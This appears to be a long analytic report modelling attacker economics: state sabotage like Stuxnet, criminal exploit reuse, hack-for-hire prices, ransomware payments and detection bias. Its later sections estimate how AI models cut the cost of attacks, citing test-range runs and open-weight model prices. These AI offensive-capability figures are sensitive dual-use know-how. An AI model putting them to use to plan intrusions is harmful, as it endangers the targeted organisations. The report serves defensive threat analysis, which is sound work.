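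The prediction doesn't depend on low persistence. With persistence at 0.93 and stealth at a guessed 0.7, the threshold on the six-point scale is only about 2.1, so high stakes would still justify immediate use. This makes Stuxnet a weak test of the model, because almost any inputs would give the same answer once the stakes are high enough.

### The cost of exposure

A state that gets caught may lose more than the tool. Write q for the probability that the victim discovers the operation and identifies the state behind it, and L for the resulting loss, such as retaliation or sanctions. The condition becomes

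p·V > μ·h + q·L.

L should leave out the loss of the capability if the analyst has already counted that through stealth.

The expected loss from exposure is greater than the value of the labour when L exceeds μ·h/q. The attack on the laboratory uses labour worth 90 points, so if the chance of exposure is 20%, L has to exceed 450 points. But the laboratory is only 10 points better than the alternatives, so an L above 50 points is enough to make the service choose one of them instead, assuming they carry no such risk.

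For Stuxnet, exposure could easily have cost the attackers more than labour. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, estimates in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and that each side valued Iran's nuclear programme at roughly $10 billion a year. If the operation cost $300 million and the attackers expected a 50% chance of exposure, the expected loss from exposure would have exceeded the cost of the operation if being exposed cost them more than $600 million.

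Nobody has put a monetary value on the actual loss. Slayton thinks the attack probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber operations. Axelrod and Iliev also count the damage to the norm against industrial sabotage as a loss. They describe an Iranian attack soon afterwards that spread to 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

The benefit is uncertain too. Axelrod and Iliev put the delay to Iran's programme at about six months, while International Security's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a summary of Slayton's research, puts it at less than three. If a year's delay is worth $10 billion, six months would be worth about $5 billion and three months $2.5 billion. Either figure is several times the cost of the operation, but a large enough loss from exposure could cancel out the gain.

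Exposure probably deters sabotage more than spying. Former US officials told reporters that intrusions with greater physical effects are harder to hide. Chinese espionage against US companies, by contrast, continued for years even though the victims often discovered it and the US government protested.

The risk of exposure changes the size of an operation only if a larger team is easier to catch. Otherwise, it affects only the decision to attack. If each extra staff-year at the laboratory adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of exposure and L is 200 points, the effective cost of a staff-year rises from 0.9 to 1.1 points. The best level of effort then falls from 96 staff-years to 6. For a prize worth 1,000 points, it falls only from 407 staff-years to about 317.

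### RAND's scale of effort

An estimate in staff-years is too precise for inputs this uncertain, so it helps to have a few broad grades. RAND divides attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, each with a matching security level for the defender. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

| Grade | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
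|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
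| OC5 | 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have much less money and expertise but already have access. The budgets leave out some of the most valuable resources of OC4 and OC5 attackers, such as existing infrastructure, legal protection and the power to intercept communications.

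The scale is rough. The dedicated team from the earlier example, with 20 specialists, two years and $20 million, has far fewer people than an OC4 operation but twice the budget. RAND describes the grades as thresholds along a continuum, so a team that falls between two of them isn't much of a problem.

The grades also give an idea of the shadow price. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a "handful" of top priorities. An OC5 operation that takes three years uses 3,000 staff-years, enough for 30 OC4 operations, and its maximum budget would pay for 100. A state should therefore choose OC5 only for a target that is worth more to it than 30 to 100 OC4 operations. The threshold is probably higher still, because experts of this quality are scarce.

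This fits RAND's observation that even the most advanced states run such operations infrequently. Public records can't show how often, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. The experts also disagreed more about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what attackers in the lower grades can do.

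### Evidence for the strategic value

The weakness of this approach is that the analyst can choose V freely. Rearranging the formula for the best effort gives

V = μ·k·e^(h/k),

so there is a value to justify any effort. If the service spends 96 staff-years on the laboratory, the analyst can conclude that the designs were worth 500 points to it. If it spends 1,000, they must have been worth about 3,800. An analyst who works out V from the attack can never find that the model was wrong.

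Axelrod and Iliev's other cases have a similar problem. To explain why China used its capabilities for everyday espionage when the stakes were only moderate, Axelrod and Iliev suggest that it may have expected those capabilities to have low persistence or high stealth. They also apply the model to China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. The model favoured waiting for higher stakes, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too soon. They may be right, but the case could equally be evidence against using the model to predict what states do.

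To avoid this, the analyst needs evidence of V that doesn't come from the attack. One source is what a government has given up in pursuing the same goal by other means. Slayton points to the revenue that the United States and Iran each sacrificed in their dispute over the nuclear programme. The cost of alternatives also sets an upper limit on V. If a state could develop a technology itself in two years for $2 billion, stealing it is worth at most $2 billion plus the value of having it two years earlier.

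Official priorities can help rank targets. Nearly three-quarters of the 231 offensive cyber operations that US intelligence services carried out in 2011 were against top-priority targets, according to the leaked budget. A target that matches none of a state's known priorities is unlikely to draw an OC5 operation, though the state may keep some priorities secret.

Evidence about k is also scarce. In 2015, Slayton asked an organiser of a National Security Agency defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took, but the organisers hadn't recorded this. Slayton doubts that anyone can predict the chance of success precisely, and describes even the Stuxnet figures as order-of-magnitude estimates made in hindsight.

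The analyst should therefore set ranges for V, μ and k before looking at how much effort a state has spent, and use them to make a prediction that evidence could disprove. For example, if a state wants a company's technology only for its own industry, it should spend less effort on that company once it has obtained equivalent technology elsewhere.

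## Check the models against records of real attacks

Predictions about criminals are easier to check than predictions about states, because antivirus companies and email providers record millions of criminal attacks. If the models are right, criminals should reuse old exploits for as long as they can, save manual work for promising victims, and ignore targets that are easy to break into but hard to make money from.

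### Attackers put off paying for new exploits

An exploit is a fixed cost, so an attacker who has one that works should be slow to pay for another. Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, turn this idea into a rule. Write n for the number of machines on which the old exploit still works, r for the revenue per machine, n′ for the number of machines on which a new exploit would work, and c′ for the new exploit's cost. The attacker switches when

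n′·r − c′ > n·r.

The old exploit's cost doesn't appear because the attacker has already paid it. As owners update their software, n shrinks until switching pays.

Suppose a million machines run the same program and each is worth 15 cents to an attacker. The attacker's old exploit works on all of them at first, but each year owners repair half of the machines that are still open to it. A new exploit that works on all of them costs $50,000, so it would net $100,000. The attacker should switch when the old exploit works on fewer than two-thirds of the machines, which takes about seven months. If the new exploit costs $100,000, the wait is about 19 months.

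The rule also implies that attackers should use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second flaw in the same version exposes hardly any more machines.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, extend the model over time. Of N machines, the current exploits work on a share θ at first, and adding a new one at cost C would raise this share to θ′. Owners repair machines at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. The attacker adds the new exploit after a time

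T = (1/δ)·ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ))·(θ′ − θ)·N].

Attackers wait longer if the exploit is expensive, and less if they earn more from each machine or if the exploit gives them access to many new machines.

These directions are more useful than the dates the formula gives. In the model, old exploits keep bringing in money after the attacker adds a new one, so the new exploit adds only the machines the old ones can't compromise, and these are worth the same whenever the attacker starts. An attacker who planned a single update and wanted only to maximise profit would therefore add the exploit immediately or never. The delay comes from an extra condition that compares the gain from waiting with the revenue from one machine.

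To test the idea, Allodi and Massacci used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers between July 2009 and July 2012. They paired earlier and later attacks on the same computer and checked whether both used the same flaw. In all four types of software they studied, the later attack most often used the same flaw as the earlier one. A later attack was more likely to use a different flaw only after about 800 days, and even after 1,000 days about 20% still used the old one.

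The prediction that attackers would use only one exploit per version did less well. It held for browser plug-ins but not for servers, where attackers used a second flaw in the same version at least as often as a flaw in a different version. It held for Internet Explorer only after Allodi and Massacci removed one pair of flaws whose exploits shared nearly all their code. A second exploit that takes almost no extra work fits the theory, but they found this explanation only after the prediction had failed.

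The regressions in the 2021 study used 2.3 million observations. With controls for the type of victim, all four effects had the predicted sign, but the model explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked.

Attackers also concentrate on a few flaws. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi examined 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws. The most-attacked tenth of flaws accounted for 96.5% of attacks on Windows and 91.3% of attacks on browsers, but only 31% of attacks on plug-ins.

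Mass attacks may change slowly for reasons other than work aversion. Perhaps only a few people can write good exploits, although Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in criminal markets. Old malware can also keep spreading without anyone deciding to reuse it. Microsoft repaired the flaw behind the Conficker worm in October 2008, yet more than a decade later Dodson, Beresford and Thomas put the number of active infections at 500,000 in *When will my PLC support Mirai?* The records are good evidence that mass attacks change slowly, but weaker evidence of why. They also predate AI tools that make exploits easier to write, which should lead attackers to adopt new ones sooner.

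### Few people face manual attacks

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014), a Google study of criminals who take over email accounts by hand, counted nine cases a day per million active users in 2012 and 2013. That is about one case a year for every 300 active users. The count includes cases that Google caught before the hijacker had finished.

These attacks combine mass and manual work. The hijackers got most passwords through phishing and would take any account that seemed likely to yield enough money. They spent an average of three minutes judging what an account was worth and abandoned those that seemed worth too little. They spent another 15 to 20 minutes on each promising account. If one account in ten is promising, this method takes 45 to 50 minutes for every ten accounts, while fully working through all ten would take three to four hours. The hijackers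 therefore behaved much as Herley's model of target selection predicts, except that they chose their targets after getting into the accounts.

Contacts of earlier victims were also at greater risk. Over 60 days, hijackings were 36 times as common among 3,000 of these contacts as among 3,000 random users. That factor is imprecise, because at Google's average rate only one or two of the random users would have been hijacked in that time, but the difference is too large to be chance.

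Mass attacks reach far more people. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.2 billion malicious emails sent to Gmail users over five months. In an average week, about 17 million users received at least one, and most of those who received any phishing emails got only one.

Even mass attackers reached some people more than others. People whose details had leaked in a data breach had about five times the odds of receiving a malicious email, though this factor varied widely from week to week. The most active Gmail users also had about five times the odds of inactive ones. This is probably because criminals email whatever addresses they can get cheaply. An analyst can therefore expect some differences in exposure even when attackers do no work on individual targets.

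A campaign's size is a poor guide to the effort behind it. In a study by Simoiu and colleagues, 91% of about 406,000 phishing campaigns involved fewer than 1,000 emails. Some of these small campaigns may have been targeted, but the researchers think attackers keep changing their campaigns to avoid detection, so one mass operation could look like many small ones. The study also relied on Gmail's own filters, which miss some attacks, and took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when malicious email was unusually common.

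### What it costs to attack one person

In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues measured the price of targeted attacks by ordering them. With Google's permission, they contacted 27 services that offered to break into email accounts and tried to hire them to attack 34 accounts belonging to invented people. Ten services never replied, nine refused the work, three took the order but did nothing, and only five made a real attempt.

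Sellers delivered the promised password or emails for five of the 34 accounts, at prices from $100 to $460. This success rate is a poor guide to how often attacks on ordinary victims would succeed, because the researchers sometimes cooperated by entering passwords and security codes. Their finding that most of the sellers couldn't or wouldn't do the work is more reliable.

Better protection raised the price of hiring someone to break into an account. Attackers doubled their price when they learned that an account required a code as well as a password. One service's advertised price for breaking into a Gmail account rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018. At $384, a buyer who wants a profit would lose money on most people's accounts, though a buyer with a personal grudge may still pay.

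Google then searched its records for logins that matched the methods of three of these services. It found that 372 real accounts had been attacked over seven months, or about 640 a year. Ready-made phishing kits affected more than 12 million users a year, about 19,000 times as many. At $400 per account, the three services would have earned less than $150,000 from these Gmail accounts even if every attack had succeeded.

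The 372 accounts are a minimum, since Google could not count people who received a fraudulent message but never entered their password, and the three services were only part of the market. But Google would have to have missed an enormous number of targeted attacks for them to be as common as mass phishing.

### Vulnerable machines that criminals leave alone

Industrial controllers operate physical equipment such as factory machines and heating systems. Nearly 100,000 of them were directly reachable over the internet when Dodson and colleagues studied them, and many would accept commands without a password. Security researchers had warned for almost a decade that criminals would attack them on a large scale.

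Dodson and colleagues tracked more than 10,000 of these controllers over four years. More than 60% stayed at the same internet address for years, and fewer than 25% ever received a software update. An attacker would have had plenty of time to develop an exploit and use it.

To find out whether anyone was trying, the researchers examined a year of records from 120 honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks, in 22 countries. About 1,000 of the 80,000 interactions were attempts to change how the equipment behaved. All but nine of these came from versions of Mirai, malware for household devices, and targeted decoy routers rather than controllers. The researchers also searched 70 million posts on hacking forums and found fewer than 30 relevant threads about industrial systems. They discarded posts in other languages, including 165 in Russian, so they may have missed some interest.

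Fixed costs explain part of this. The largest group of connected controllers from one manufacturer had fewer than 10,000 devices, compared with 2.5 billion Android devices. If an exploit costs $50,000, an attacker has to make an average of at least $5 from each of 10,000 controllers to break even, even if the exploit works on all of them. Controllers also have little computing power to steal and rarely hold data that a criminal could ransom.

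Dodson and colleagues call this explanation incomplete. They compared seven large-scale attacks and found that the criminals also needed suitable tools, enough skill and some confidence about how the victims' machines would respond. Most criminals adapt tools that more skilled people have made. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, relied on an exploit that the National Security Agency had allegedly developed and another group had published, so the attackers avoided the fixed cost of developing it.

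A target can therefore become attractive quickly even if its value doesn't change. Dodson and colleagues expect this to happen to controllers as they come to share software with consumer devices. Their model can't be used to predict when, because it lists the conditions for an attack but doesn't quantify them. They also built the model from successful attacks and tested it on only one population that criminals had ignored.

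The companies that own the controllers are less safe than the controllers. Ransomware on ordinary Windows computers has shut down industrial companies, including the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. Attackers who can stop a factory with existing tools don't need to develop an exploit for its controllers. Analysts should therefore not mistake the effort aimed at one type of equipment for the effort aimed at the company.

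### Ransomware and the most valuable victims

Ransomware is a good test of whether targeted attackers seek out the most valuable victims, because criminals choose both the victim and the price. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, reports in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) that groups such as Akira attack many mid-sized firms at low cost, demand less and get paid more often than average, while other groups spend more on each break-in and choose large companies.

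Victims' growing refusal to pay could explain both strategies. According to HIPAA Journal, the share of victims who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, when the average payment was $376,941. Attackers therefore earned an average of about $87,000 per victim, counting those who paid nothing. If 85% had still paid the same average amount, attackers would have earned about $320,000 per victim. Criminals can make up for the loss by attacking more cheaply or by finding victims who will pay more.

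Suppose one group attacks mid-sized firms and gets $140,000 from 30% of its victims, an average of $42,000 per victim. Another group attacks large companies and gets $2 million from 10% of its victims, an average of $200,000. For the same number of victims, the second group earns more profit unless each of its attacks costs at least $158,000 more than the first group's.

Payments in 2026 fit the idea that a few victims hold much of the value. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives an average payment of $1,880,612 for the second quarter, five times the figure from the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the median rose only from $140,000 to $150,000. A few very large payments raised the average, many of them from law firms after a group called Silent Ransom threatened to publish stolen legal records. A few payments in one quarter can't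 establish a trend, but they show how much a criminal can gain by choosing the right victims.

Most victims are still not large. Coveware found that the median victim had 362 employees in the third quarter of 2025, up 27% from the previous quarter, according to Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low*. Coveware also doubts that larger targets reliably pay more. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that some thefts of data from well-known companies earned the attackers very little, because large companies increasingly see no benefit in paying to keep stolen data private.

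Larger organisations also defend themselves better, but the difference is modest. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of organisations hit by ransomware, those with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees. Attackers therefore succeeded 66% of the time against the smaller organisations and 54% against the larger ones, so they need to earn only 22% more per success from the larger ones to make up for the better defences.

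Payment rates depend on who is counted. Sophos found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom, about twice Coveware's share for 2025. Coveware's figures come from its own cases, while Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries. An analyst should try both rates, because the higher one roughly doubles the criminal's expected income.

### Targeted attacks that nobody records

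Mass attacks are easy to count because they leave the same traces on many machines. A targeted attack may leave traces on only one network, and the attacker has good reason to hide them. Lee notes in *Who's next?* that attackers send some malicious emails to only a few chosen people, which makes the emails hard to detect. Allodi warns that his data do not represent targeted attacks, because one such attack would be negligible among millions of others.

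Honeypots have a similar problem, because an attacker who wants to enter a particular factory has no reason to attack a decoy elsewhere, except by mistake or as a test. The nine attacks on industrial decoys therefore show that some attackers had the necessary skills, but not how often they used them against real factories.

The effect on the numbers is simple to calculate:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (detection rate for targeted attacks ÷ detection rate for mass attacks).

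Suppose there are 1,000 successful targeted attacks and a million successful mass attacks, a true ratio of 1 to 1,000. Defenders detect 90% of the mass attacks. The table shows what they would record at different detection rates for targeted attacks.

| Targeted attacks detected | Number recorded | Recorded ratio of targeted to mass attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 to 1,800 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 to 9,000 |
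| 1% | 10 | 1 to 90,000 |

An analyst who took the last row literally would think targeted attacks were 90 times rarer than they are. Correcting the count requires the detection rate, which nobody knows because nobody can count the undetected attacks.

This bias matters less for the general population than for valuable targets. If Google had found only 1% of the accounts that the three hack-for-hire services attacked, the true number would be about 64,000 a year. There would still be nearly 190 phishing-kit victims for each of those accounts, so the conclusion that most people never face a targeted attacker would hold.

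Low detection rates can hide most of the danger to an organisation that states want to spy on. They also make the attackers look less skilled than they are. Suppose major criminal groups and state-sponsored groups each carry out 500 successful operations. If defenders detect 40% of the criminal operations and 5% of the state-sponsored ones, they record 200 and 25 respectively. State-sponsored groups then carry out half of the operations but account for only 11% of the records.

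The same doubt applies to differences between industries. Virus Bulletin's *Research paper profiles victims of targeted attacks* (2015) describes a Symantec study in which organisations working in national security and international affairs had the highest risk of targeted email attacks, as the models predict for attackers who want information. But these organisations may also look harder for attacks, which would exaggerate the difference.

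Delays in discovering attacks add another error. If spies break into 100 companies a year and each break-in stays hidden for three years, investigators will know of only 200 of the 500 break-ins after five years. They will have found none from the last three years, even though the rate never changed.

A company's own clean record is weak evidence that nobody has broken in, for the same reason. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a dedicated team has broken into a company, and the company would notice one in ten such break-ins. If it has noticed nothing, the chance falls only to 47%. If it would instead notice nine in ten, the chance falls to 9%.

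## Recalculate costs when AI does the work on each target

Most of these records date from years when a person had to do the work on each target. AI models can now do much of that work, so the analyst's cost estimate has to use the price of running a model in place of a specialist's wages.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* models an attack as worthwhile when p·V − C > 0, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the target, and C is the cost of the attack. If an attack succeeds one time in ten and takes $5,000 of work on each target, the target has to be worth more than $50,000. If a model does the work for $50 with the same success rate, that threshold falls to $500. A dental practice that was never worth attacking at the higher cost may easily be worth attacking at the lower one.

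The break-even value falls less if some of the work still needs a person. If collecting the money takes $2,000 of human work after each success, the break-even value falls from $52,000 to $2,500. The manual step accounts for $2,000 of that $2,500, so its cost now largely determines which targets are worth attacking.

Cheaper attacks also weaken the counting objection. Suppose Herley's two million attackers each spend $10,000 a year. At $5,000 per target, together they could attack four million people, or about one internet user in 1,600. At $50 per target, they could attack 400 million, or about one in 16.

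Attackers can also be less selective. In the earlier example with a density of 1 in 10,000, an attacker who spent $1,000 per target to gain $20,000 had to look for features about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. At $10 per target, features five times as common are enough, and a company's industry might be such a feature. The density of viable targets also rises, because more targets are profitable to attack at the lower cost.

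### What the 2025 experiments cost

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to change every term in their simple model in the attacker's favor, raising the profit per victim and the number of victims and lowering the cost of finding a flaw. They also argue that unreliable AI is good enough for crime. If 10% of attempts fail because the AI hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

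To measure profit per victim, Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A standard tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% were correct. Searching the whole collection cost $1.50 with the standard tool (one cent per employee) and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models (40 to 67 cents per employee). They calculate that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40. They warn that people email passwords less often now, so the comparison between the tools is more useful than the number of passwords each found.

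A more capable model also worked out from the emails that one employee was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching everyone's emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, but $3,000 per usable secret if only one employee in 150 has one.

The same researchers spent $270 to have a model look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were severe. The model cost $90 per severe flaw, but people also had to check all 54 reports. If each check took an hour at $50 an hour, the checking would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model.

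In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which a language model ran the attack on each computer and wrote a personalized ransom note, for about $0.70 a run. They used models that anyone can download. Their experiment began on a computer the attacker already controlled, and it left out negotiation and payment. If one victim in 100 pays, an attacker who spends $0.70 per victim needs a ransom of $70 to break even. If getting into each computer costs another $50, the break-even ransom rises to $5,070. The prototype is good evidence that running the attack and writing the note have become nearly free, but it provides no evidence about the cost of the other steps.

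### When personalised phishing pays

The price of a message matters most when yields are low. In the pharmaceutical spam campaign, a 4.5-fold rise in yield would have justified spending an extra $0.000028 per message. A model that personalised each message for a tenth of a cent would cost about 36 times that. With a starting yield of 1 in 10,000 and the same $100 per success, the same 4.5-fold rise would be worth 3.5 cents per message, 35 times the model's price. AI therefore makes personalisation worthwhile for many phishing campaigns, but not for the cheapest spam.

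According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, criminals were already using AI against people on a large scale in 2025, while most AI attacks on software were still confined to research. It cites increases of 135% in social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker) and 260% in voice phishing since the adoption of ChatGPT. These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

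### Prices and success rates in 2026

The figures for attacks on software quickly went out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended range. Bowley (2026) calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would still have been cheaper, faster and more reliable.

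By December this was no longer a safe assumption. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
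| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A specialist costs $300,000 a year, or roughly $150 an hour, so $168 pays for little more than an hour of their time.

One model couldn't break into this network at all, and a later one did it every time for a few hundred dollars. Tracking only the price per unit of computing would have missed this larger change, so a forecast of attack costs also needs to allow for sudden jumps in what models can do.

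The $168 covers only the use of the model, so a real crime would cost more. The test network had no money to extract, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a criminal using the public version would have to get around.

Models whose weights anyone can download avoid that obstacle and cost less. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of equally long attempts on the weakly defended range. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two of which are downloadable. DeepSeek's model got less far, so these figures exaggerate its price advantage. On tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it was still about 45 times cheaper, at $0.28 per task against $12.50.

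Human time can still cost more than running the model. When AISI tested its own systems, a model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The model cost less than £150 to run, and the whole project less than £1,000. But analysing the source code produced so many reports that the most experienced engineers had to pick out the important ones. Sorting reports is probably a bigger burden for defenders, because an attacker needs only one correct report.

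Extra spending on a single attack also seems to keep helping. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing used, with no plateau. If the chance of success likewise rose by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, the most profitable effort would be about 4.3% of the target's value, or $43,000 for a $1 million target. Effort would then grow in proportion to value instead of leveling off as it does with the simple success function. But performance on a test range is not the same as a chance of success, so this is only another shape to try for the success function.

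### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Attackers have begun to respond to these prices. Martin (2026) reported on 24 November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in such attacks in several sectors since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found that these tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. It also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

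This agrees with the calculation. A forgotten key to a company's database was always a weakness, but finding it took hours that an attacker could better spend on other targets. A company that relied on nobody bothering to look has lost that protection, even if its security hasn't changed in the past year.

Three weeks before the NCSC's report, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true because the attacks since September have mostly used old weaknesses. The rise also fits NCSC analysts' earlier predictions for the period to 2027. But an analyst can't estimate the effort per target from "a marked rise" without a count of attacks.

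### How cheaper work changes the estimate

For an ordinary company, the main change is that more mid-value targets become worth attacking. A very valuable company was already worth attacking, so the more important change for its analyst is that a dedicated team costs less and more attackers can afford one.

Take the team from the earlier example, with 20 specialists, two years and a total cost of $20 million for a 10% chance of success. Suppose AI lets five specialists do the same work, which cuts wages from $12 million to $3 million. Suppose it also cuts the cost of tools from $8 million to $2 million and adds $1 million of computing. The total falls to $6 million and the break-even value from $200 million to $60 million. With the simple success function, k falls from about $190 million to $57 million, and the best effort changes as follows:

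| Value of the target | Best effort before | Chance of success before | Best effort after | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | 0 | $32 million | 43% |
| $200 million | $10 million | 5% | $72 million | 72% |
| $1 billion | $315 million | 81% | $163 million | 94% |

Compared with before, attackers spend far more on the $200 million target and only about half as much on the $1 billion one. The larger target is still in more danger, because attackers now get more than three times as much work for each dollar. An analyst who tracks only attackers' spending could therefore wrongly conclude that the threat to the larger target has shrunk.

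The lower cost of tools is an assumption, but models have started to find the kind of flaw that brokers sell. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Its successful runs also cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at the same price per unit of text.

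The number of capable attackers can matter as much as the cost of each attack. Suppose five groups can afford the $20 million attack and each has a 10% chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If 20 groups can afford the $6 million version and each still has a 10% chance, that figure rises to 88%.

Downloadable models make this more likely. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model whose weights became public in November 2026 matched a closed model from June on three new ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. AISI thinks downloadable models still trail closed ones by roughly the four to seven months it measured in July. If that lag continues, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November, could become available for anyone to download between about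 March and June 2027.

### Whether well-resourced states gain much

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought AI would help criminals much more than states. They wrote that states attempting sophisticated attacks already had all the resources they could need, and that the models of the time were unlikely to help them much.

The first half of this argument was doubtful even then. In 2011, the National Security Agency made full use of only 12% of the foreign machines it controlled, because it lacked people to work on them. Running a model on the other 60,527 machines at $168 each would cost about $10 million, or 1.6% of that programme's budget. The work would differ from an attack on a test range, so the figure only indicates scale, but it suggests even the best-funded agencies have had plenty of work for cheap labour.

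States have also started using AI for attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a US government contractor and argues in the same report for faster development of AI for attack and defence, so it has an interest in the threat being taken seriously. The FBI's warning is better evidence. Martin reports that the FBI found criminals and state-sponsored groups using the same AI hacking tool.

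But states might adopt AI because it is cheap and still gain only a little from it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much more a state can achieve with AI. The claim that states gain little was reasonable for the models of early 2025, which rarely found new flaws in well-tested software, but it applies poorly to the models of late 2026, which do find such flaws.

The top states may even extend their lead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises a view from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that the most advanced AI operations will probably remain limited to highly capable states, because these states have the money, data and expertise to adapt models or build their own. Most other groups will rely on models made by others.

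A more productive state will not necessarily put more effort into its hardest targets. In the earlier example, 100 people could attack a laboratory for an average gain of 100 points or run 50 small operations for 90 points in total. If AI lets them run ten times as many small operations, and there are enough good targets, those operations bring in 900 points. The shadow price of a staff-year then rises from 0.9 to 9 points, so the laboratory is worth attacking only if AI also cuts the work there to about 11 staff-years. But if only 50 small operations are worth running, ten people can do them all, and the other 90 are free for targets like the laboratory. The analyst should ask whether the state is likely to run out of easier work.

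### What more layers of defence can do

Defenders can use the same models. The head of the NCSC said large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. But David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technologists, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

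Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how much extra defence it takes to offset a huge rise in the number of attempts. Older automated attacks repeat the same method, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all. AI could make every attempt different. If each of n defences fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past all of them is

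1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

If an attacker must get past ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. Adding 17 equally weak defences keeps the chance below 0.1% even for five million attempts. Less than a threefold increase in defences offsets a millionfold increase in attempts, because each added defence cuts an attempt's chance of success by 57%.

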